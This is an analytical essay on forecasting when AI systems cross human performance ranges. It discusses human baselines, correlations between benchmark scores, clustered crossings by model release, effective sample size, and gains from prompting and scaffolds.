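Researchers disagree about which people to compare models with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the model. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) objects to a standard human capability. It prefers to use human data to fix a scale and then show where different groups of people fall on it. Forecasters of takeoff need something like this, because a single average doesn't show how wide the human range is.

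### The old durations on equal terms

Even if human scores were measured perfectly, crossings on new tests would look too fast, because researchers leave out questions that every current model can answer. Suppose AI improves steadily and takes twenty years to cross the human range in some skill. If a new test covers only the stretch from 75 to 95 percent of the way up, models will get through it in four years, even though progress hasn't sped up. GPQA is probably an example.

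Besides covering too little of the human range within each subject, the record may include too many subjects in which models improve quickly. METR suspects that researchers tend to build tests in areas where they expect progress soon. Tests also tend to use tasks that are cheap to run and score, and developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers.

Linked scales avoid some of the first bias because they do not start again with each new test. On the Policy Lab's scale, going from the level of average people to that of top performers takes about five years, from late 2022 to October 2027. Most of the average people had not studied the material, so they are a fair match for the beginners and untrained volunteers in the older case studies.

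| Task | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | untrained volunteers | one practised annotator | 3 years |
| Technical tests | average people | domain experts | about 2.5 years |
| Technical tests | average people | top performers | about 5 years, by forecast |
| Go | beginners | top-ranked player | over 30 years |
| Chess | beginners | human record | 49 years |

The tops of the human ranges are harder to compare. Kasparov and Ke Jie had spent most of their lives on one game, while the top performers used for language models include someone who scored 90 percent on a mathematics test. That test has a maximum score, and the best mathematicians can do far more than it can measure. If the true top were twice as far above the experts, models would need about seven and a half years to cross the range at the same pace. That is still much faster than in chess or Go, so differences in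 the endpoints are unlikely to explain the whole difference in speed.

The five-year figure resembles the invented case in the earlier pooling calculation. That case lowered the estimated typical crossing from 20 years to 10 for a forecaster who set τ at 1. The five-year figure deserves somewhat less weight, because it is partly a forecast and the Policy Lab removed tests on which models did badly. It also covers only skills that can be tested with short technical questions.

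The pace may have increased since the Policy Lab made its forecast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR report based on internal data from Anthropic. METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the best models had gained 1.6 units a year instead of 0.8 from October 2025, they would have reached the Policy Lab's mark for top performers around autumn 2026, a year earlier than it forecast.

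METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered that share very uncertain. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. If the estimate is right, AI is already helping to speed up its own progress through the human range, which is the example AI Impacts gave of when the historical rate would be a poor guide.

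## Correlations between benchmark scores

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale gives each model a single number, which makes sense only if models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others. Across hundreds of language models, scores on different tests are strongly correlated, and a single statistical variable accounts for most of the variation. But models can still pass people on different tasks years apart, even when the correlations are perfect, because correlations among models don't measure how well people do.

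### From many scores to one

Suppose four models take three tests, with these invented scores in percent.

| Model | Science | Coding | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 20 | 27 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 80 | 67 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 60 | 73 |

A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. Here science correlates at 0.8 with both coding and law, and coding correlates at 0.6 with law. The order of the models changes a little from test to test, but C and D beat A and B on every test.

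*Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. It usually begins by rescaling each test to a variance of 1, so three tests have a total variance of 3. In the example, the best weights are 0.61 for science and 0.56 for both coding and law. The resulting sum, called the *first principal component*, has a variance of 2.47, or 82 percent of the total. Because the weights are nearly equal, it ranks the models in the same order as their average scores. The second component, the difference between coding and law, accounts for another 13 percent.

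*Factor analysis* starts from an assumption about where the scores come from. In the simplest version, the rescaled score of model *i* on test *j* is

*x*ᵢⱼ = *l*ⱼ*f*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

where *f*ᵢ is the model's general level, *l*ⱼ is the test's *loading* (how strongly the test depends on that level), and *e*ᵢⱼ is whatever is peculiar to that model on that test. If these remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 have a correlation of 0.72. When every test has a substantial positive loading, *f* is a *general factor*. If one factor cannot reproduce the correlations, researchers add more.

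Psychologists developed these methods for human intelligence tests. They still disagree about whether the general factor in people is a real capacity or just a summary, but the calculation is the same in either case. The percentage of variation that the first component accounts for depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7, the first component accounts for 85 percent of the variation with two tests, 76 percent with five and 73 percent with ten. Even with two unrelated tests, it accounts for 50 percent.

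### What researchers found

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word), together explained 82 percent of the variation. The correlations between these factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could still underlie them.

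The sample was small for such a complicated statistical model. It had almost as many tasks as language models, and 17 of the 29 language models came from OpenAI and Cohere. The three factors also fit the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index for which researchers usually want at least 0.90.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared a larger sample, 591 models from a public leaderboard, on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor explained 66 percent of the variation. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor explains 40 to 50 percent. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower abilities as well, but found only one, a mixture of reading and specialist knowledge.

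The choice of tests accounts for some of the difference from people. All 12 tests used text, and nine consisted of questions from MMLU. Many were far longer than any test a person could sit through, which reduces the effect of luck on scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. Tests on similar subjects were not always more strongly correlated. Scores on ethics and health questions had a correlation of 0.98, while the lowest of the 66 correlations, 0.35, was between scores on two sets of elementary mathematics questions.

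*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied 77 models trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in their benchmark scores, and the first three for about 97 percent. Within each family of models (different sizes built in much the same way), the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation. The same amount of computation produced different levels of capability in different families.

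The team also used the components to accurately predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, using only data from weaker models. This is better evidence for a shared dimension than a high percentage of variance explained, because a summary of old scores could easily have failed to predict performance on a new kind of task.

The general factor also appears in newer and harder tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten tests, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult set of expert questions. One factor explained 75 percent of the variation, and the tests' loadings on it ranged from 0.77 to 0.94.

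### Whether the factor is weakening

Newer models are better at almost everything, so a sample that covers several years could produce a general factor from release dates alone. Krakauer checked this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), using 19 models and five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variation, and still accounted for 77 percent after he subtracted each test's linear trend over time. Models that scored above the trend on one test therefore usually scored above it on the others.

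Krakauer also found that the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77 percent among seven from the following six months. He attributes the fall to developers specializing their models, after a period when they had all mainly built larger versions of the same design. But the average score also rose from 59 to 80 percent, and correlations can fall simply because a test no longer separates models well as they approach the maximum score.

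Seven models is also a very small sample. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores within each test, the first component's share reached about 58 percent in one shuffle out of twenty. In a separate analysis with four tests, its share fell to 64 percent after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but that figure comes from only four models, too few for the shuffling check. He found no statistically reliable second factor in any sample large enough to check. These data can't establish whether the decline is real.

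Krakauer also sees trade-offs between skills, such as knowledge and coding, because most of the correlations turn negative once he removes the general factor (the first component). The method produces much of this effect. Once a model's overall level is subtracted, its remaining scores must be positive on some tests and negative on others. With five tests and equal weights, the remaining correlations have to average about −0.25 if the leftover variation is similar on each test. Krakauer's weights are almost equal and his average is −0.24, so the negative average is not evidence that developers have to give up one skill to gain another.

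### Large models, small models and relatives

Differences in scale can create a general factor even when skills are otherwise unrelated. For example, ten small models might average 30 percent on each of two tests, while ten large models average 80 percent. Within each group, scores on each test have a standard deviation of about 10 points, and scores on the two tests are uncorrelated. Across all twenty models, the correlation between the tests is still 0.86.

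In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that much of the published work has this problem, and that the main factor is often a proxy for model size. In Burnell and colleagues' study, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of size. Kearns instead builds a statistical model in which scale affects several capabilities, which in turn affect the scores, with some error. This model fit leaderboard data more parsimoniously than ordinary factor analysis and did not need the dominant factor. It also predicted scores on held-out tests better than Ruan and colleagues' method.

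In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with parameter count, and the tests' average loading on it was 0.81. If parameter count affects scores only through the general factor, holding parameter count constant would lower the average correlation between tests from 0.73 to roughly 0.67, so it explains little of the correlation in this sample. However, parameter count is a poor measure of scale, because developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of data. Training computation might explain much more.

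Whether the shared cause deserves the name "general intelligence" matters less for a forecast of crossings. If more computation raises many scores together, a developer who adds computation will improve many skills at once. But the cause does affect how long the pattern will last. If skills move together because developers keep enlarging the same kind of model, the correlations could weaken when developers start spending more on training for particular tasks. In a small example of this, Burnell and colleagues found that models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text.

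Leaderboards also contain many closely related models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models in *AI Cartography* and point out that many are modified copies or combinations of a few originals. A family with hundreds of entries can dominate the analysis and make the results look more certain than they are. Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models to 591, partly by removing those with similar names and the same size. Their results were nearly the same in larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, so near-copies probably did not create the general factor. However, this filter could miss models that were built from the same original but have very different names.

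Hardy and colleagues also tested six possible factor structures on the answers to individual questions. The most successful combined a general factor with a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. It predicted answers held back from the fitting with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 for the general factor alone. Six separate factors without a general one also scored 0.95, but they reproduced the correlations between questions less well. A model's overall level therefore helps predict its answers, but some of its performance is specific to each benchmark.

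Model size was linked to about 40 percent of the variation in scores. Size was related much more consistently to the general factor than to raw scores across kinds of models. Even so, when greater size improved scores on one benchmark, scores on another sometimes fell.

### The model behind the capability indexes

The Policy Lab's scale uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. The method assumes that each model has one capability, *C*, and that each test has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. The predicted score, as a fraction of the maximum, is

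score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. If the slope is 1, a model one unit higher should score 73 percent and a model three units higher 95 percent. With a steeper slope, scores rise from near zero to near the maximum over a smaller range of capability.

A computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match the known scores. An old model and a new one that have no test in common can still be compared if a third model shares a test with each. The zero point is arbitrary, since adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from which Lee took the scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, uses the same kind of statistical model with different units.

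Giving each model a single capability is a strong assumption, because it implies that a model that beats another on one test should beat it on all of them, apart from chance. Lee's comparison doesn't fit this assumption, since Astra led in mathematics and Fable in software engineering. One number can still summarize the large difference between a model from 2023 and one from 2026, but it is less useful for comparing two leading models from the same month.

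Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found that, after the general component, the next largest pattern in scores separated Anthropic's Claude models from many of their rivals. Models high on this second component, which the essay calls "Claudiness", tended to be good at tasks that require using tools but weaker at vision and mathematics. The essay also discusses whether scores rise together because skills carry over from one area to another or because developers work on every benchmark at once. Correlations cannot distinguish between these explanations, since either would produce them.

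### Why human baselines need not fall together

Whether a model has passed people depends on how its score compares with theirs, and correlations between models' scores don't measure this. Adding 30 points to every model's score on one test would leave that test's correlations unchanged, as long as no score exceeded the maximum. Factor analysis also ignores average scores, because it subtracts each test's average before it begins.

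Two invented tests both have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so every model gets the same score on each and their scores correlate perfectly, but people score 27 percent on the first and 95 percent on the second. Real human baselines can differ by almost as much, as with the 34.5 percent on MMLU and 83.7 percent on SimpleBench. Suppose the best model starts at −1 and gains 0.8 units a year, the rate on the Policy Lab's scale.

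| Year | Best model's capability | Its score on both tests | Compared with people on test 1 (27 percent) | Compared with people on test 2 (95 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 27 percent | level | behind |
| 1 | −0.2 | 45 percent | ahead | behind |
| 2 | 0.6 | 65 percent | ahead | behind |
| 3 | 1.4 | 80 percent | ahead | behind |
| 4 | 2.2 | 90 percent | ahead | behind |
| 5 | 3.0 | 95 percent | ahead | level |

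The model matches human performance on the two tests five years apart, even though every model has scored the same on both. In general, if the human baselines are *H*₁ and *H*₂ on the models' scale, and the best model gains *v* units a year, it reaches them (*H*₂ − *H*₁)/*v* years apart. Grace's premise that skills cross the human range at different times can therefore hold even if all of them depend on one general factor.

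The general factor does change the relation between her two premises. With separate programs for separate tasks, progress in chess could speed up without bringing the crossing in Go any closer. If one capability drives every score, *v* is the same for all tasks. Doubling it halves both the time AI takes to cross the human range on each task and the time between crossings, so the gap in the example would shrink from five years to two and a half. On this view, *g* and *t* fall together, but *g* reaches zero only if the human baselines are at the same height.

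Tasks that depend only weakly on the general factor can spread the crossings out further. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a pattern-completion test in two versions, one using strings of characters and the other pictures. On the multiple-choice text version, GPT-5 scored 54 percent and a group of nine people averaged 43 percent. On the pictures, GPT-5 scored about 28 percent and the best of the ten models about 49 percent, while people in an earlier study averaged 81 percent. The models' picture scores had almost no correlation with their average on standard benchmarks (0.09). Ten models are too few to measure that correlation well, but a high average on text tests clearly did not guarantee that a model would match people on the pictures.

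## Counting crossings when one release makes many

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported the model's percentile on 26 exams, and GPT-4 beat the median test-taker on at least 20 of them. GPT-3.5 had already passed the median on most of those 20, so fewer than half were new crossings. Because the new crossings all came from one model, they are much weaker evidence that foundation models cross the human range quickly than the same number of crossings by unrelated systems would be.

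### What GPT-4 passed

GPT-3.5 was already above the median on 12 of the 20 exams, including both parts of the SAT and the Advanced Placement (AP) exams in psychology and art history. On six others, GPT-4 was above the median and GPT-3.5 was below it. The remaining two are unclear because AP exams have only five grades, each covering a wide band of test-takers. Two more exams could also be crossings, because GPT-4's own band on them includes the median.

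| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile | Crossed the median? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 10 | 90 | yes |
| Law-school admission test | 40 | 88 | yes |
| Graduate Record Examination, quantitative | 25 | 80 | yes |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 31–33 | 99–100 | yes |
| AP Chemistry | 22–46 | 71–88 | yes |
| AP Macroeconomics | 33–48 | 84–100 | yes |
| AP Statistics | 40–63 | 85–100 | perhaps |
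| AP Physics 2 | 30–66 | 66–84 | perhaps |
| AP Calculus BC | 0–7 | 43–59 | perhaps |
| AMC 12, a school mathematics contest | 4–8 | 45–66 | perhaps |
| AMC 10, for younger pupils | 10–19 | 6–12 | no |

The release therefore crossed the median six to ten times. The bar exam, which shows the largest jump, is also the most disputed. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no documentation in OpenAI's report for the 90th percentile. He could get close to it only with charts from the February sittings of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July, and they score lower than the July group.

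Martínez put GPT-4's score at about the 68th percentile of July test-takers and about the 62nd of first-time test-takers. Among those who passed, it was at the 48th percentile according to his abstract and the 45th according to his table, and its essay score was at the 15th. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected his conclusion. Martínez also questioned how they had graded the essays, but his percentiles take the reported score as given and change only the comparison group. On his figures, GPT-4 scored above the median for all candidates but below the median for those who qualified as lawyers.

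Other researchers found jumps on exams that OpenAI had not chosen. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) puts GPT-3.5 at the 3rd percentile of 1,255 residents on a training exam for plastic surgeons, and GPT-4 at the 97th. The share of correct answers rose from 51 to 78 percent. Nearly all the residents scored between those two marks, so a moderate gain took the model past almost everyone. The gain was smaller in *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), where GPT-3.5 earned 20.5 of 40 points on a university exam and GPT-4 earned 24, about as many as the average student.

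The longest list comes from *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024), which covers exams for medical specialists with a pass mark of 60 percent. GPT-3.5 passed none, GPT-4 passed 184 and a later version of GPT-4 passed 222. If the pass mark is the human baseline, a single release added 184 crossings.

### Two releases from 2026

More recent comparisons with people also mix new crossings with old ones. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 75.0 percent of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer. People completed 72.4 percent, and GPT-5.2 had completed 47.3 percent. On GDPval, which covers work from 44 occupations, GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83.0 percent of comparisons, but GPT-5.2 had already done so in 70.9 percent.

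Even on OSWorld, an earlier model may have crossed the human score first. OpenAI first reported 64.7 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex, but the model scored 74.0 percent with a new setting that kept screenshots at their original resolution, which is also above the human score.

A month later, Anthropic (2026) published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. Published notes on the card, *Section 2* and *Section 6*, compare the model with people on several tasks. On a virology test, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and experts scored 22 percent, but its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had already passed the experts with 48 percent. On questions about figures in biology papers, Mythos Preview scored 89.0 percent with tools, above the experts' 77.0 percent, while Opus 4.6 had scored 75.1 percent. On a task that involved predicting what biological sequences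 do, Mythos Preview's average result was above the 75th percentile of human participants.

Anthropic also wrote its own bioinformatics test. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview solved 82.6 percent of the 76 tasks that at least one of up to five experts had solved, and Anthropic considers this equal to expert performance. The model may have matched a typical expert, but it did worse than the experts combined, who by definition had solved all 76. Of these four results, all in biology, only the one on figures is clearly a new crossing.

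### Why crossings come together

A new model is usually trained with more data and computation than the last one, and both can improve many skills at once. OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after post-training, the stage in which human feedback shapes a model's answers. Both versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so GPT-4's exam skills came mainly from pretraining, the initial training to predict text.

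OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training data or the amount of computation used, so outsiders cannot separate their effects. Computation clearly had some effect, because OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth as much computation. Post-training may matter more for recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) attributes part of that model's improvement in office work to training aimed at professional settings.

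Leaked test questions can also raise many scores at once. OpenAI found 39 percent of the questions from the law-school admission test it used in GPT-4's training data, but none of those from the bar exam. Parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, had accidentally entered the training data, so OpenAI left that benchmark out of its results. It had deliberately trained GPT-4 on part of the practice set for GSM-8K, a test of school mathematics. Searching for copied text helps find leaks, but it can miss reworded questions.

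Exams written after a model's release avoid the problem of leaked questions. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) used the June 2023 paper of JEE Advanced, a highly selective Indian engineering entrance exam. GPT-4 earned 49 of the 229 marks available for questions without images. The researchers project that this would place it between the 80th and 90th percentiles, assuming it would have done equally well on the questions with images. Still, leaks are unlikely to explain all of GPT-4's high percentiles.

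OpenAI ran a similar check on Astra in 2026. The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but 39.0 percent on a new version built from flaws from the previous three months. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, dropped from 78.5 to 5.5 percent. The scores alone do not show whether the models did worse because they had seen the older flaws in training or because the newer flaws are harder to exploit.

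Similar test formats are another shared cause of crossings. Fifteen of GPT-4's 26 exams belong to the AP programme, and every question on the Polish exams has five options with one right answer. Skill at multiple choice, or training aimed at it, would help on all of these. But it is not enough by itself: GPT-4 failed every exam in eight of the Polish specialties, six of which concern the teeth or jaws, even though the format was the same.

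Finally, the developer chooses what to report. OpenAI included exams on which GPT-4 did badly, and its figures for Astra include tests on which Claude models were ahead. But OpenAI reports Astra's highest score across settings for how long the model works on a problem. The surrounding software can matter even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that, on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the organisation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A favourable choice of tests or settings biases the average itself, and adjusting the number of observations cannot correct that.

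### The effective sample size

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate how fast foundation models cross the human range on average. She has *n* crossings, with *m* from each release. Let σ² be the variance of a single observation, and let ρ be the correlation between two crossings from the same release. A high ρ means that if one crossing comes sooner than she expected, the others from that release probably do too. If different releases are independent, the variance of her average is

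σ²(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) / *n*

With *n* independent crossings, the variance would be σ²/*n*. Her data therefore carry as much information as a smaller number of independent crossings, the *effective sample size*:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose four releases each produce five crossings, for a total of 20. These count as 20 independent crossings if ρ, the correlation between crossings from the same release, is 0, and as 4, one per release, if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.73, the average correlation between tests in Ilić and Gignac's sample of models, they count as about 5.

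| Releases | Crossings from each | Total | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.73 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 9.1 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 11.9 | 5.4 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 18.2 | 10.2 | 8 |
| 1 | 184 | 184 | 184 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1 |

At 0.73, running four times as many tests on the same four models barely increases the effective sample size, while doubling the number of releases doubles it. The last row has as many crossings as GPT-4 made on the Polish exams, but their effective sample size is less than 1.5.

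In the earlier pooling calculation with τ at 1, five independent traversals averaging five years lowered the estimate from 20 years to 6. If all five came from one release with ρ at 0.73, they would count as about 1.3 independent traversals and lower the estimate only to about 9 years.

However, 0.73 is only a stand-in for ρ, which concerns the timing of crossings by leading models. Those models differ less from one another than the hundreds in Ilić and Gignac's sample, so ρ could be lower.

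Recording only whether a model crossed a baseline also weakens the correlation. If scores follow a normal distribution and half the models pass each baseline, a correlation of 0.73 between scores becomes about 0.52 between the yes-or-no results. The twenty crossings would then count as 6.5 instead of 5. But leaked questions or a generous test setting could push ρ above 0.73 if they affect everything a release is tested on.

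### Models from different companies

The formula also assumes that releases are independent, which is doubtful even when they come from different companies. OpenAI's announcement of Astra lists GPQA Diamond scores for six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All six scored between 92.6 and 96.0 percent, well above the 81.2 percent of the original experts.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined whether models also make the same mistakes. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected at random.

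On the first leaderboard, having the same developer was associated with only about 2 percentage points more agreement between two models, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more. Two accurate models from rival companies can therefore agree more than two weak models from the same company.

Random choice is a low baseline, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong answers tempting. Errors in the answer key could also make good models look alike, since they would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. This would affect the most accurate models most, because they make few real mistakes.

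Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure of similarity, which subtracts the agreement two models would reach by chance given their accuracy. That agreement can be large, since two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on about 81 percent of questions. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. A preliminary analysis suggested that harder questions explained little of this trend and that the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

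Both studies predate the leading models of 2026, and neither measures how close together in time companies pass people. But they make it hard to treat each company's release as a fresh observation. Suppose that crossings by different releases have a correlation of 0.4, an invented number, and crossings within a release have a correlation of 0.73. Each of the twenty crossings then has four close relatives and fifteen more distant ones, so the effective sample size is

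20 / (1 + 4 × 0.73 + 15 × 0.4) ≈ 2

However many releases she added, the forecaster could never get above 1/0.4, or 2.5 independent observations.

Biologists have the same problem when they compare species. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein (1985) considered using data on eight species to test whether brain size rises with body size. If the species are four pairs of close relatives, the data contain little more than four independent points. In his worst case, forty species fall into two groups of twenty relatives, and the apparent relationship depends almost entirely on the difference between the groups. He calculated that the forty species were equivalent to closer to three independent points than forty.

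Felsenstein solved this by comparing how much related species had changed since they separated. With a known family tree, eight species provide seven independent differences. Someone studying AI could similarly treat the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as one observation and the change from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as another. But companies rarely publish enough about how they built their models for anyone to draw a complete tree. Felsenstein also assumed that separate branches evolve independently, whereas AI companies read the same research and train on much of the same text.

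He allowed one exception, for traits that adapt almost immediately to the current environment, so that ancestry has no lasting effect. Even then, two traits may be correlated only because both respond to the same surroundings. For AI, popular tests could be those shared surroundings. If every company trains its models to do well on them, even unrelated models would improve together.

### What the clustering is evidence of

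Dependence between crossings makes a list of them weaker evidence about speed, but their clustering is itself evidence of a shared cause. GPT-3.5 was clearly below the median on 12 of the 26 exams, and GPT-4 was clearly above it on six of those 12. If 12 separate programs had taken those exams, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of crossing between the two releases, the chance of six or more crossings would be about 1 in 1,800. If a single cause drives most of the skills and had the same one-in-ten chance of arriving in that period, a cluster of this size would be far less surprising.

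One release cannot settle the matter, because twelve independent programs that each had an even chance would also produce six crossings on average. Several releases are more informative. OpenAI's three models added 0, 184 and a net 38 passes on the Polish exams, whereas an even rate would have meant about 74 each. Independent crossings at a constant rate would almost never be so uneven, so something moved many results together between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Leaked questions or a shared format could be part of the cause. With enough releases and fresh tests for each, researchers could estimate ρ directly from such unevenness instead of inferring it from correlations between scores.

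When ρ is higher, a list of crossings provides less information about *t*, the time AI takes to cross the human range on one task, but stronger evidence that skills improve together. That evidence counts against Grace's premise that different skills cross at different times, at least for tasks with similar human baselines. The exams have more similar baselines than most work does, because many are for people at similar stages of education.

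A shared cause also affects what a forecaster should expect from the next release. Suppose ten tasks each have an even chance of crossing. If they are independent, the chance that at least nine cross is about 1 percent. If they all depend on one cause, all ten cross or none do, with a 50 percent chance of each. The average number of crossings is five in both cases, but the shared cause makes a sudden jump and a complete stall much more likely.

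## Experiments that hold the model fixed

A model can pass a human baseline without new training if people find a better way to use it, such as changing the prompt, giving it tools or letting it use more computation on each question. Researchers call this *elicitation* and study it by running the same weights (the model's parameters) under different conditions and comparing the scores. Because the weights stay the same, any difference beyond chance comes from how people used the model. Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 can't isolate this effect, because GPT-4 was a newly trained model.

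### Prompts, votes and scaffolds

Step-by-step, or chain-of-thought, prompting often starts with a few worked solutions for the model to imitate. Each step the model writes becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next one. The reasoning can be ten times as long as the answer, so each answer can take up to ten times as much computation.

Voting means sampling many answers to the same question and submitting the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and spreads the rest evenly over six wrong answers, at 10 percent each. One sample is usually wrong, but a vote over a hundred samples is almost always right. If one wrong answer instead comes up 45 percent of the time, a vote over enough samples is almost always wrong. Voting therefore helps when errors are scattered but hurts when one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

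A scaffold, or harness, is software that runs the model repeatedly and gives it tools, memory or feedback. One scaffold, LATS, lets a language model write a program, test it, reflect on the failures and try other approaches. With LATS, GPT-3.5 did better on a set of programming problems than GPT-4 did with an ordinary prompt, but it used about eighty times as much computation per problem.

### Gains measured in training computation

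A gain in mathematics is hard to compare with a gain in programming. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training computation would have to grow to improve the score as much as the method does. If a model trained with computation *C* scores as well with the method as a model trained with *C*′ scores without it, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

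Google trained versions of its PaLM model with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much computation to train. On two sets of mathematics problems, step-by-step prompting improved the smaller version more than switching to the larger one did. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimated that the prompting was equivalent to about a ninefold increase in training computation.

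They did no experiments of their own and calculated the gains from other researchers' results. Some of the methods they reviewed involve extra training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, and so do not hold the weights fixed. These four do:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | about 2 on two tests, over 26 on another | roughly 5 to 50 times |
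| Step-by-step prompting | about 9 on several tests, less on others | up to 10 times |
| The LATS scaffold | over 10 on programming problems | about 80 times |
| A million samples instead of a thousand (AlphaCode) | over 100 on programming contests | 1,000 times |

A ninefold gain equals about ten months of progress if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, as Redwood Research estimates, or two years if it triples each year, as Davidson's takeoff report assumed. A good prompt could therefore make a crossing happen a year or so earlier.

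These conversions apply only to the tests in question. More training computation tends to improve a model at many tasks, while a method can help with just one. Davidson and colleagues also warn that researchers may have chosen tests on which their methods do especially well, and that a large gain may mean only that extra training barely raises the score. One of their estimates, for a model with additional scientific training and voting, is 1,200,000, and they consider some of the estimates implausibly high.

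### Passing people on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People and AI systems both get two attempts. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes 120 of the evaluation tasks and keeps another 120 semi-private for its leaderboard. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that o3 scored no more than 3 percent when ARC Prize first tested it. ARC Prize lists the average human score as 60 percent.

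*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system built around three existing models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3. The system scored 72.9 percent on the semi-private tasks, while GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 alone scored 37.6 percent. Land's results table shows that the 54.0 percent his abstract reports for Gemini 3 Pro alone is the score of a system that the start-up Poetiq built around that model. Land's scaffold therefore added 20 points to GPT-5.2's score, at about twenty times the cost per task.

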